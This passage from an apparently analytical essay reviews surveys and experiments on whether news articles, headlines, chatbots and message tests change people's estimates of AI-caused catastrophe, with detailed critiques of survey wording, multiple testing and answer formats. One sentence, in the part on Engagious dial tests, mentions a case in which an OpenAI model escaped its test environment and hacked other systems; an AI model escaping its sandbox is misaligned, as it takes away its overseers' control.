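If newcomers change their views more than informed readers do, the effect should shrink as an argument becomes better known. Between the two rounds, the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any items rose from about 7% to 12%, probably because of the attention that followed ChatGPT's release. The average shift did not shrink, at about 8 points across the seven items, but the items differed between rounds and most people were still newcomers. By 2026, the Existential Risk Observatory found that 34% named AI unprompted, so showing people the original items again would now test this better.

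Views on policy also changed. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, support for a six-month pause on training models more capable than GPT-4 rose from 24% to 39%. It reached 54% among people who saw the CNN or CNBC item, both of which argued for that pause. These participants may have agreed with the recommendation they had just heard without changing their view of the danger much. Agreement in a survey also does not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained public mobilisation.

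The Observatory did not question the same people again later. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but that research was about other messages. The surveys therefore measure beliefs within minutes of exposure, when the effect is probably largest.

### Newer studies of alarming texts

A more careful study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found that an alarming text changed some beliefs about AI but not others. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little or no effect. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, the researchers also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. They excluded anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a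 reading test, so inattention is less likely to explain the results than in the other surveys.

The reported Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence that readers' views changed. The factor was about 147,000 for whether AI is good or bad for society, on which readers became less positive, and about 37 for confidence in safety testing, which fell. Factors this large mean that some change almost certainly occurred, but they don't measure its size. The evidence was inconclusive about whether readers changed their views on humans losing control of AI, the topic closest to p(doom). Views on whether AI would replace human workers appeared to change little or not at all.

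The result on society is the most reliable of these, because people answered the same question both times. Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after about safety testing and loss of control, always in the same order. If the later questions tended to get gloomier answers, confidence would have fallen even without the packet. Another 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI and answered the same questions, so comparing the groups could have separated the effect of the packet from the effect of changing the questions. But for the Doomsday readers, the researchers only tested whether the average change differed from zero.

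In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or, for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain, and participants reacted similarly to the WIRED article and a vivid scenario of the near future. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a small or moderate difference.

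### Asking people whether they changed their minds

An outreach pilot got a much more dramatic result by surveying people only once. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts and then asked whether it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Of these, 79% said they were more concerned, 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement for AI safety, concluded that public concern is very easy to influence.

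The possible answers were "less concerned", "no change" and three degrees of "more concerned", which suggests to participants that the researcher expects their concern to rise. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who may have wanted to please him. The survey did not measure beliefs before the reading, so nobody can check the changes participants reported.

Even without these problems, people are poor judges of how much their own attitudes have changed. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that people asked how their attitude changed often report the attitude itself. Someone who has worried about AI for years may learn nothing from a text but choose "much more concerned" because it is the closest option to "very concerned". A survey of people who were already worried could therefore record a large rise in concern when no one's concern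 had changed. Graham and Coppock propose asking people what their attitude would have been if they had not known the information. According to *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, the usual question gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than this alternative.

The two question formats can give very different results. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test of both after a new variant of COVID emerged. When asked directly about change, 39% of respondents were more concerned and 16% were less concerned, a net rise of 23 points. With the alternative format, the figures were 17% and 8%, a net rise of 9 points.

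Wilson's 79% and the 20% who moved up in the AI Impacts poll are not directly comparable, since Wilson's texts were longer and people can become more concerned without changing their p(doom). But the results for expert opinion are hard to reconcile. In Wilson's survey, 80% of those who read the text about worried experts said it had made them more concerned, while the expert-opinion argument ranked last of eleven in the AI Impacts poll. Differences in wording may explain part of this, and so may the fact that Wilson asked readers whether their concern had changed, while AI Impacts measured p(doom) before and after they read the argument.

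Wilson also misreads the pilot's effect size of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. The number measures how much the four texts differed from one another, and those differences were small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average and an explanation of why AI systems might seek resources had the lowest, but the pilot can't establish that one works better than the other.

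Measuring twice also has a weakness, because people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. Even so, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2022) considers repeating a question a much better way to detect change than asking people whether they have changed. In Graham and Coppock's experiments, asking people for their current opinion just before asking how it had changed substantially reduced the exaggeration.

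## Randomised experiments with alarming and reassuring messages

Randomised experiments avoid the main weakness of these surveys, the lack of an unexposed group. Several have tested messages about AI, and most found that alarming messages make people somewhat more worried. They provide much less evidence about reassuring messages, because some participants read about AI's benefits but none read an argument that AI will not cause a catastrophe.

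### Headlines about existential risk

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They tested what they call the distraction hypothesis, the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

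Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, and nobody took part twice. Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. The headlines all warned of existential risk in the first group, described AI's immediate harms in the second, and described its benefits in the third. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

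The warnings of existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 0.28 points higher than in the control group in February and 0.25 points higher in June. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step and the rest not changing their rating. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 points. This effect was proportionally smaller, at about 3% of the length of the scale, compared with 6 or 7% for the two rises on the 5-point scale.

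These ratings differ from p(doom) because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can believe that AI is capable of ending humanity while thinking it almost certainly won't. After the February study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question might be mixing different judgements, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be. The likelihood question is much closer to p(doom), but for existential risks the article only charts each group's average rating and gives no figure for how much the warnings changed it. The best-supported finding is therefore that people came to think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, which doesn't necessarily mean they thought one much more likely to happen.

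### The problem of many tests

The result on the ten-point scale is also statistically weaker. The usual 5% threshold for significance, a *p*-value below 0.05, works reasonably well for a single test, but Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance (18 for the first study, 27 for the second and 24 for the third). If all 69 had been false, about three or four would still have passed the threshold by luck (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one passing would have been about 97% (1 − 0.95⁶⁹).

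To deal with this, Hoes and Gilardi also report *p*-values adjusted for the number of tests. The simplest adjustment multiplies each *p*-value by that number. Theirs was evidently milder, but it still raised the *p*-value for the ten-point scale from 0.04 to 0.25, far above the threshold. The two effects on the five-point scale stayed significant, with adjusted *p*-values of 0.01 or lower.

Failing the correction doesn't show that an effect is absent. All three estimates point in the same direction and two of them are solid, so the ten-point result is probably a real effect that was too small for the study to measure well. Because the hypotheses were registered in advance, readers can count the tests and judge how many significant results to expect by chance.

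### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Contrary to the distraction hypothesis, people who read about existential risk mostly didn't give AI's immediate harms lower ratings than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential warnings | *p* | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
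| Capability (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was a fall, and it just missed significance after correction. The June study is good evidence against that fall being real. The June result's *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, but hardly with a fall of 0.42. The studies did differ, as half of the May participants were British and each person in May rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in June rated all of them. But among 69 hypotheses, one such result could be due to chance and doesn't need a special explanation.

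On the five-point scale, the warnings raised ratings of AI's capability for immediate harm by half to two-thirds as much as they raised ratings of its capability for existential harm. Some of the effect may therefore have little to do with extinction. People who have just read five gloomy headlines may think worse of AI in general, or the rise may be partly a demand effect. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the others cannot rule out either possibility. A stricter test would compare people who read about existential risk with people who read about immediate harms, because both groups read something alarming.

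Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. The experiments support this for individual readers, but it is harder for a government office to work on two problems than for a person to worry about both. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

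In the June study, participants rated existential risks well below immediate ones on both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. One would expect human extinction to score higher than misinformation or job losses, so some people may have been answering a different question, such as how much the issue matters to them now.

The experiments also tested headlines rather than full arguments. A headline and an article's opening lines can report that someone is worried, but they have little room to explain why, so readers cannot check the premises or whether the conclusion follows from them. The experiments show how a short run of alarming news affects people's ratings, but a complete argument might have a larger or smaller effect.

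### Articles about AI's benefits and harms

For an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024, from a panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and everyone outside the control group also read a mock news article of just over 400 words. In one version, AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, better public safety and teaching tailored to each student. The other covered the same topics but warned of serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write.

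Participants then rated the future effect of AI on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the article on harms lowered it by 0.80. When asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, readers of the benefits article moved 0.24 points towards the benefits, and readers of the harms article moved 0.67 points towards the risks. The researchers report identical figures and *p*-values for support for developing AI, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

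People's views moved towards the article they had read, but the article on harms moved them at least twice as far. It also affected broader attitudes, which the other article did not. Its readers became more supportive of federal regulation of AI (by 0.21 points), more inclined to think that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications (0.31) and less confident that science can overcome problems without creating new ones (0.22). The difference may be because bad news carries more weight, because the benefits were already more familiar, or because the article on harms was better written, and an experiment with only one article on each side can't distinguish between these explanations.

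The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with their article. The control group had no article, so its hurried participants stayed in unless they failed a separate attention check. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about harms. Random assignment no longer ensures that the control group is comparable to the other two, since people in a hurry may have different views about AI from people who read carefully. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because both groups lost their fastest readers. Those two groups' ratings of AI's future effects differed by 1.20 points, a fifth of the length of the scale.

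Much shorter messages had done very little. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 58% of people who read no message supported the development of AI, compared with 59% of those who read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and 55% of those who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A passing mention of extinction apparently had less effect than 400 words on everyday harms. The extra detail may be one reason, but the experiments also used different questions, and Bingaman and colleagues showed pictures with some of their messages.

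### Fearful and hopeful warnings

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that, unlike those two, gave people a detailed account of how AI might cause a catastrophe. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Johanna, who ran it for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans between a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could lead to catastrophe if bad actors misuse them or people lose control of them. The "fear" article covered only the danger. The "hope" article also described promising efforts to reduce it, and the "mixed" article moved from fear to hope.

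Participants rated the level of existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Ratings rose most among readers of the fear article, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article, or about 6 people and 27 if the four groups were the same size. The share who chose 1 fell to a third of its level in the control group. Johanna also asked how likely a catastrophe was within five years and within ten, and the groups ranked in the same order.

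Demand effects are a weaker explanation for the gap between the fear and hope articles than for the gap between either article and the control group, because readers of both articles could tell that the survey was about the dangers of AI. But there was only one article for each tone, and Otto, whose Existential Risk Observatory ran the earlier surveys of news articles, pointed out in a comment that some other difference between the two texts might have caused the gap between them.

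Johanna attributes the result mainly to fear, because readers who reported feeling more of it also rated the risk higher. The fear article lost some of its advantage because people found it less credible. This part of the analysis is less secure than the comparison between articles, because the experiment randomised which article people read but not how frightened they felt. Someone who already considers AI dangerous will probably find an article about the danger more frightening, so the belief could be causing the fear.

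All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, though the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna suggests that these readers had more faith that regulation would work. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear and hope articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks.

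Johanna says that the work, a first study done over one summer, tested too many things without robust hypotheses. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's study, it has no count of registered hypotheses that could be used to correct for multiple tests. The main result, that an article about catastrophe raises ratings of the risk, is the least likely to be a fluke because it appeared on every measure of existential risk.

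### The effects compared

The experiments used different scales, so the table below shows each shift as a percentage of its scale's length. For example, a shift of 0.80 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 13% of the scale's six-point length. Where the source gives only the share of people who chose an answer, the table shows the change in that share.

| What people read | What they rated | Result | In common units |
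|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on existential risk, February 2024 | AI's capability for existential harm | +0.28 on 1–5 | 7% of the scale |
| Headlines on existential risk, June 2024 | AI's capability for existential harm | +0.25 on 1–5 | 6% of the scale |
| Headlines on existential risk, June 2024 | AI's capability for existential harm | +0.31 on 1–10 | 3% of the scale (not significant after correction) |
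| Article on AI's harms | AI's effect on daily life | −0.80 on 1–7 | 13% of the scale |
| Article on AI's benefits | AI's effect on daily life | +0.40 on 1–7 | 7% of the scale |
| Article on AI's harms | Whether benefits outweigh risks | −0.67 on 1–7 | 11% of the scale |
| Article on AI's benefits | Whether benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 on 1–7 | 4% of the scale |
| Fearful article on catastrophe | Existential risk is "extremely high" | 9%, against 2% in the control group | 7 points more people |
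| One sentence on AI's dangers | Support for developing AI | 55%, against 58% in the control group | 3 points fewer people |
| One sentence on AI's benefits | Support for developing AI | 59%, against 58% in the control group | 1 point more people |

This conversion is crude because two scales of the same length may not be equally easy to move along, and a change in the number of people who give one extreme answer is a different kind of quantity from a change in an average. Still, most of the effects are close to the five percentage points that Coppock considers typical of a persuasive message on any subject, so people don't seem unusually easy or hard to influence about AI. The largest effects come from the article about everyday harms and are on general opinions of AI, which may be easier to change than a belief about extinction.

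None of these results is an average probability, so none can be converted into odds. Two people who both choose "extremely low" might mean probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a million. The results are therefore of little use for telling Bayesian updating from parallel persuasion.

### Testing parallel persuasion

Parallel persuasion implies that opposite messages push people in opposite directions, and the Science Communication experiment supports this for AI in general. Its main results combine all participants, so they don't show whether people with different starting views moved by similar amounts. The researchers leave differences between demographic groups to future work.

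Hoes and Gilardi came close to testing both predictions on existential risk. They asked one group about existential risk after giving them text about AI's benefits. Their article charts this group's ratings but doesn't report how far they differed from the control group's, or compare initial sceptics with people who were already worried. The data are public, and because each sample was balanced for ideology, other researchers should at least be able to check whether liberals and conservatives responded alike.

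That check would provide some evidence about 2024, but perhaps not about now. The YouGov figures show liberals and conservatives moving apart on whether AI might end humanity, so people might now take the same headlines partly as signals of what their political group believes.

The best evidence on how sceptics respond comes from the low end of Johanna's scale. Because people were assigned to groups at random, about the same share of each group would have answered "extremely low" if nobody had read the fear article. Among those who read it, the share was a third of the control group's. On balance, then, about two-thirds of the people who would have answered "extremely low" gave the risk a higher rating after reading about it. This counts against the idea that alarming articles make most sceptics hold their view more firmly. It doesn't show that sceptics moved as far as everyone else, since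 a person who goes from 1 to 2 leaves the bottom category just as a person who goes from 1 to 5 does.

A proper test would need a group that read arguments against AI catastrophe, and none of these experiments had one. Headlines about AI's benefits give a reader little reason to lower her p(doom), because she can consistently believe that AI will cure diseases and that it may later kill everyone. The benefits article in the Science Communication experiment has the same limitation, and the questions there weren't about extinction. Johanna's hope article presents the danger as real and describes what people are doing about it. Field, who found no significant effect of warnings on AI experts, gave the comparison group a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. That article is mildly reassuring but doesn't rebut the warnings in the other texts.

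The missing group matters for interpreting all the other results. If an essay arguing that AI is safe would lower people's ratings by as much as an alarming essay raises them, the shifts would mostly show that people lean towards whatever they have just read, and would be weak evidence about which case is stronger. If the reassuring essay had a much smaller effect, that would be some evidence that readers find the case for danger better, or at least more gripping. The closest available evidence comes from the AI Impacts round that printed counterarguments under each argument. People became less worried in that round, but the counterarguments were not randomly assigned.

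### Conversations with chatbots

Chatbots could make such an experiment easier to run, since the same program can argue either side and answer each person's objections. So far they have mostly argued one side, without a comparison group. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* is an account of one such chatbot by its makers. "X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people that AI threatens humanity's survival. Users can rate how much the conversation changed their mind, up to "completely changed my mind".

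Those ratings are hard to interpret. One of the chatbot's makers worries that the people who leave a rating may not be representative of its users. Some users gave it 0 because they already agreed. A couple of AI safety researchers rated it positively, although they had presumably been convinced long before. They may have meant that they liked the answers. The same confusion between approval and changed beliefs affects Wilson's pilot.

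*P(doom) versus AI optimism* compares two groups to test whether contact with AI changes people's attitudes to it. One group had a short conversation with a popular chatbot before answering questions about AI, and the other went straight to the survey, as PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* explains. A pleasant chat might make someone less afraid of AI, or an impressive one more afraid, without either containing an argument.

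Researchers could test arguments by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that argues that AI will cause a catastrophe, one that argues that it won't, or one that talks about something unrelated, and asking everyone for their p(doom) before and after the conversation. The transcripts would also show which objections people raised, which a survey about a fixed text cannot.

### Message tests measure appeal

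Campaigners often use another kind of study, in which people compare messages and choose the ones they like best. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, ran one with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs came first, children also scored well, and existential risk came last. They conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

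The conclusion depends on how the study measured a message's performance. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least, and it scores zero if they pick it as each about equally often. This method, called maximum difference scaling, has an advantage over ratings from 1 to 5 because people can't call every message very compelling. But the scores are only relative, so some messages would score lower than others even if all 18 were good.

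Nobody in the test stated a p(doom) before or after, so it didn't measure whether the messages changed that estimate. The message about jobs may have won because most people already worry about jobs and liked seeing that worry expressed, in which case it would have changed their beliefs little. A message about extinction might seem far-fetched next to three others and still raise a reader's estimate from 1% to 3%. Johanna's experiment suggests this can happen, since the article about catastrophe shifted beliefs among the same general public that ranked existential risk last.

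The results also vary more between demographic groups than the paper's summary implies. Existential risk ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, whereas the summary describes it as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, though they also concern catastrophe. Each theme had three messages, so a single weak one can drag down the average. In the mental health theme, one message about an AI therapist scored so badly that the average would have been about zero without it.

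Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor performance of existential risk messages to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling with dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. They want people to sign petitions and contact politicians, and for that purpose a message's appeal may matter more than belief.

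A more recent test suggests that people may respond better to messages about existential risk when they are part of a longer story. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women and ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down to show their reaction as they listen. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one sequence in support of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to a case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then turned to future catastrophe. The dials recorded reactions to each part but didn't measure whether listeners came to think a catastrophe was more likely. Researchers could test this by giving half of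 the listeners the same material in the opposite order, adding a group who heard none of it, and asking everyone for their p(doom).

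## Whether survey answers about AI catastrophe express settled opinions

All these experiments treat a survey answer as a report of what someone believes. But many people may never have considered how likely AI is to cause human extinction before taking a survey, and they can still give a number. When that number changes, it is hard to say they revised a belief. Political scientists have argued about this problem since the 1960s.

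### Nonattitudes and measurement error

Philip Converse studied a survey that put the same political questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, when chance alone would have produced ten. Answers were among the least stable on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. On that question, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have brought more change. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on the question and that everyone else answered more or less at random. He called these answers nonattitudes, meaning answers people make up on the spot because they have no existing opinion.

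In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion at all, the share fell to about a tenth or less. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about real but very obscure bills and found that the answers were not entirely random. People seemed to guess from a bill's name what it was about and then answer from more general views they already held. Someone with no opinion on AI and extinction could likewise answer from a general feeling about technology.

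In 1975, Christopher Achen reinterpreted Converse's results, arguing that people have real and fairly stable opinions but that vague questions measure them badly. Someone who wants the government to build houses but not power stations has no single right answer to the question about private business, and may answer differently depending on which she has in mind. After estimating this measurement error and removing it, Achen found that the underlying opinions hardly changed. Educated and politically interested people were also about as inconsistent as everyone else, which suggests that the questions caused the inconsistency.

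Either account can explain the thirteen in twenty. Suppose 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% toss a coin each time. All of the first group and half of the second will give the same answer twice, which makes 65% in total. Now suppose everyone has a fixed opinion, but the question measures it correctly only 77% of the time. People will give the same answer twice if the question measures their opinion correctly both times or neither time, which again makes 65% (0.77² + 0.23²). Two interviews therefore can't distinguish the accounts, but ten could, because about 30% of people would give the same answer all ten times if Converse is right and only about 7% if Achen is.

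Few people would sit through ten interviews, so researchers usually ask several questions on the same subject and average the answers. If people have real opinions that surveys measure imprecisely, the errors should mostly cancel out and leave a stable average, whereas averages of random answers would still vary from one interview to the next. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder tried this in 2008 and found that averages were much more stable than single answers. Their result favours Achen, although an average over many economic questions may measure a broad political leaning rather than an opinion on any one policy. Another test is to compare informed and uninformed people, since Converse's account implies that most of the instability should come from the uninformed.

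In the studies described so far, each person gave a p(doom) only once or twice, so the results can't show which account fits better. The questions themselves may be unclear. In a comment on the AI Impacts polls, one reader said it would be hard to answer without knowing what "substantially disempowered" meant. Even someone with a firm view of AI could interpret that phrase differently on different days.

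### Considerations that come to mind

John Zaller offered a third account in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. He thought most people have many, often conflicting reasons to favor one side or the other, which he called considerations, rather than a finished opinion or no opinion at all. When an interviewer asks a question, people answer from the few considerations that come to mind first. Zaller and Stanley Feldman found that people who mentioned conflicting considerations when explaining their answers were less consistent from one interview to the next.

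Suppose a person has eight considerations about AI, such as a chatbot that helped with her tax return, a film about killer robots, a news story about a rogue agent and the thought that people can always switch a machine off. Two of the eight suggest that AI will cause a catastrophe and six suggest that it won't. Whenever someone asks for her p(doom), three come to mind at random, and she answers with the percentage of those three that point to catastrophe. Her answers will average 25%, but she will say 0% about a third of the time, 33% about half the time and 67% about one time in ten. Her answers vary this much even if the question is clear and her considerations never change.

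On this account, asking for her "real" p(doom) may be a mistake, because she has a stable tendency to give low answers but no particular number in mind until someone asks.

### How the answer format changes p(doom)

If people form an estimate only when asked for one, the answer format should affect it. In the AI Impacts polls, people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button showing a range. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Nathan Young suggests that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

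People also changed their answers much more often with the slider, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice without remembering it. Some of the apparent changes of belief were therefore just imprecise answers. People who used buttons changed their answers about as often as those who typed, which surprised Katja Grace because a change has to be fairly large to show up on a button. People who type may also think in rough ranges and stick to round numbers, and so rarely make small changes either.

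Buttons also make averages less accurate, because researchers have to turn each range into a single number. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, which is about 2% for the range from 1 to 5% and 11% for the range from 5 to 25%. Someone whose estimate goes from 4% to 6% then counts as moving up nine points, while someone who goes from 6% to 24% counts as not moving. The choice of ranges and numbers could easily affect the result when the average shift is only 1.3 points.

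Changing the format had a far larger effect in another project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. For comparison, the institute asked 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, some of the same questions, according to an article that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

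The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them ten known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

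The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, whereas the arguments in the AI Impacts polls multiplied the average reader's odds by about 1.07. Taken literally, the higher estimate makes extinction from AI by 2100 about 6,000 times as likely as dying from lightning, and the lower one makes it a hundredth as likely as dying from lightning. The typical participant probably did not have a settled opinion that matched either estimate.

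The fall was only about two percentage points, though. Odds are the better measure if people mean their small numbers literally, but many may not. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in an interview about the surveys (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. For them, a large change in odds could reflect a different choice of number for "very unlikely".

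Another survey supports this reading. When the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger says these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just want to say that the risk is very low. If they want to say the risk is very low, they do have an opinion, and Achen's account fits them well because their opinion stays the same while the format determines the number they choose.

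The new format both showed people examples and had them answer in the form "1-in-X". To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign people to one of four groups, with percentages or "1-in-X" and with or without the examples. They could also test formats on questions with known answers, such as how many people die from lightning. Karger describes early results from a project of this kind, where some formats produced more accurate answers than others. That would help forecasters choose a format, but a format that makes people more accurate about lightning doesn't necessarily capture what they already thought about AI.

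Asking for percentages may inflate people's estimates of unlikely events. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, discusses a survey that asked Americans what proportion of adults are transgender, own a car and so on. Navarro writes that, predictably, people will greatly overestimate the size of small groups and underestimate that of large ones. People who are unsure tend to hedge toward the middle of the scale, so someone who thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely could still answer 10%. Others may say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

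In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% said there was no chance. A report could accurately describe the typical American as quite worried or hardly worried, depending on which figure it used. Rethink Priorities cautions that people may not understand what their percentages imply and that different answer options could produce very different results.

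### Prompted and unprompted concern

Questions that avoid probabilities give equally mixed results. In the same survey, 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But 68% said that in daily life they worried at most a little about AI's negative effects. These answers are compatible, because someone can want the government to watch for asteroids without worrying about them. Still, agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and people can do it without having thought about the subject before.

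Researchers can ask open questions to find out what people think of unprompted. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks answers to an even more open question, about the main problem facing the United States. The table compares these results with those from questions that mention AI.

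| What people had to do | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | Americans, June 2023 | 59% agreed |
| Say how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | Americans, September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | Britons, 2023 (YouGov) | About 17% picked AI |
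| Name three likely causes of extinction without a list | Britons, 2024 | 9% named AI |
| Pick the single likeliest cause of extinction from a list | Americans, April 2023 | 4% picked AI |
| Name the country's most important problem without a list | Americans, autumn 2026 (Gallup) | About 1% named computers or technology |

The two British polls come closest to a fair comparison. About twice as many people chose AI from YouGov's list as named it for Rethink Priorities, even though YouGov's respondents made fewer choices each. The opposite happened with climate change, which 38% chose from the list and 58% named unprompted. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of extinction from AI until they see it listed, and then find it plausible. This is roughly what Zaller's account would predict. People may instead think of AI unprompted but worry that saying so will make them look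 silly, and seeing it on the list reassures them.

Rethink Priorities had looked for signs of such embarrassment in an April 2023 survey of 2,444 Americans. Nine percent said AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. Respondents also guessed what percentage of other Americans thought so, because someone embarrassed by a belief may be more willing to attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%. Some people may therefore have understated their own fears, but they may also have just overestimated other people's.

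The wording of questions about concern makes the high totals harder to interpret. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many said the same about protecting workers, and nobody had to choose between the two. Long lists of dangers can also prompt concern. When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 possible problems with AI, 75% had an average score above "somewhat concerned", though many of them had probably not been thinking about all 16 before the survey.

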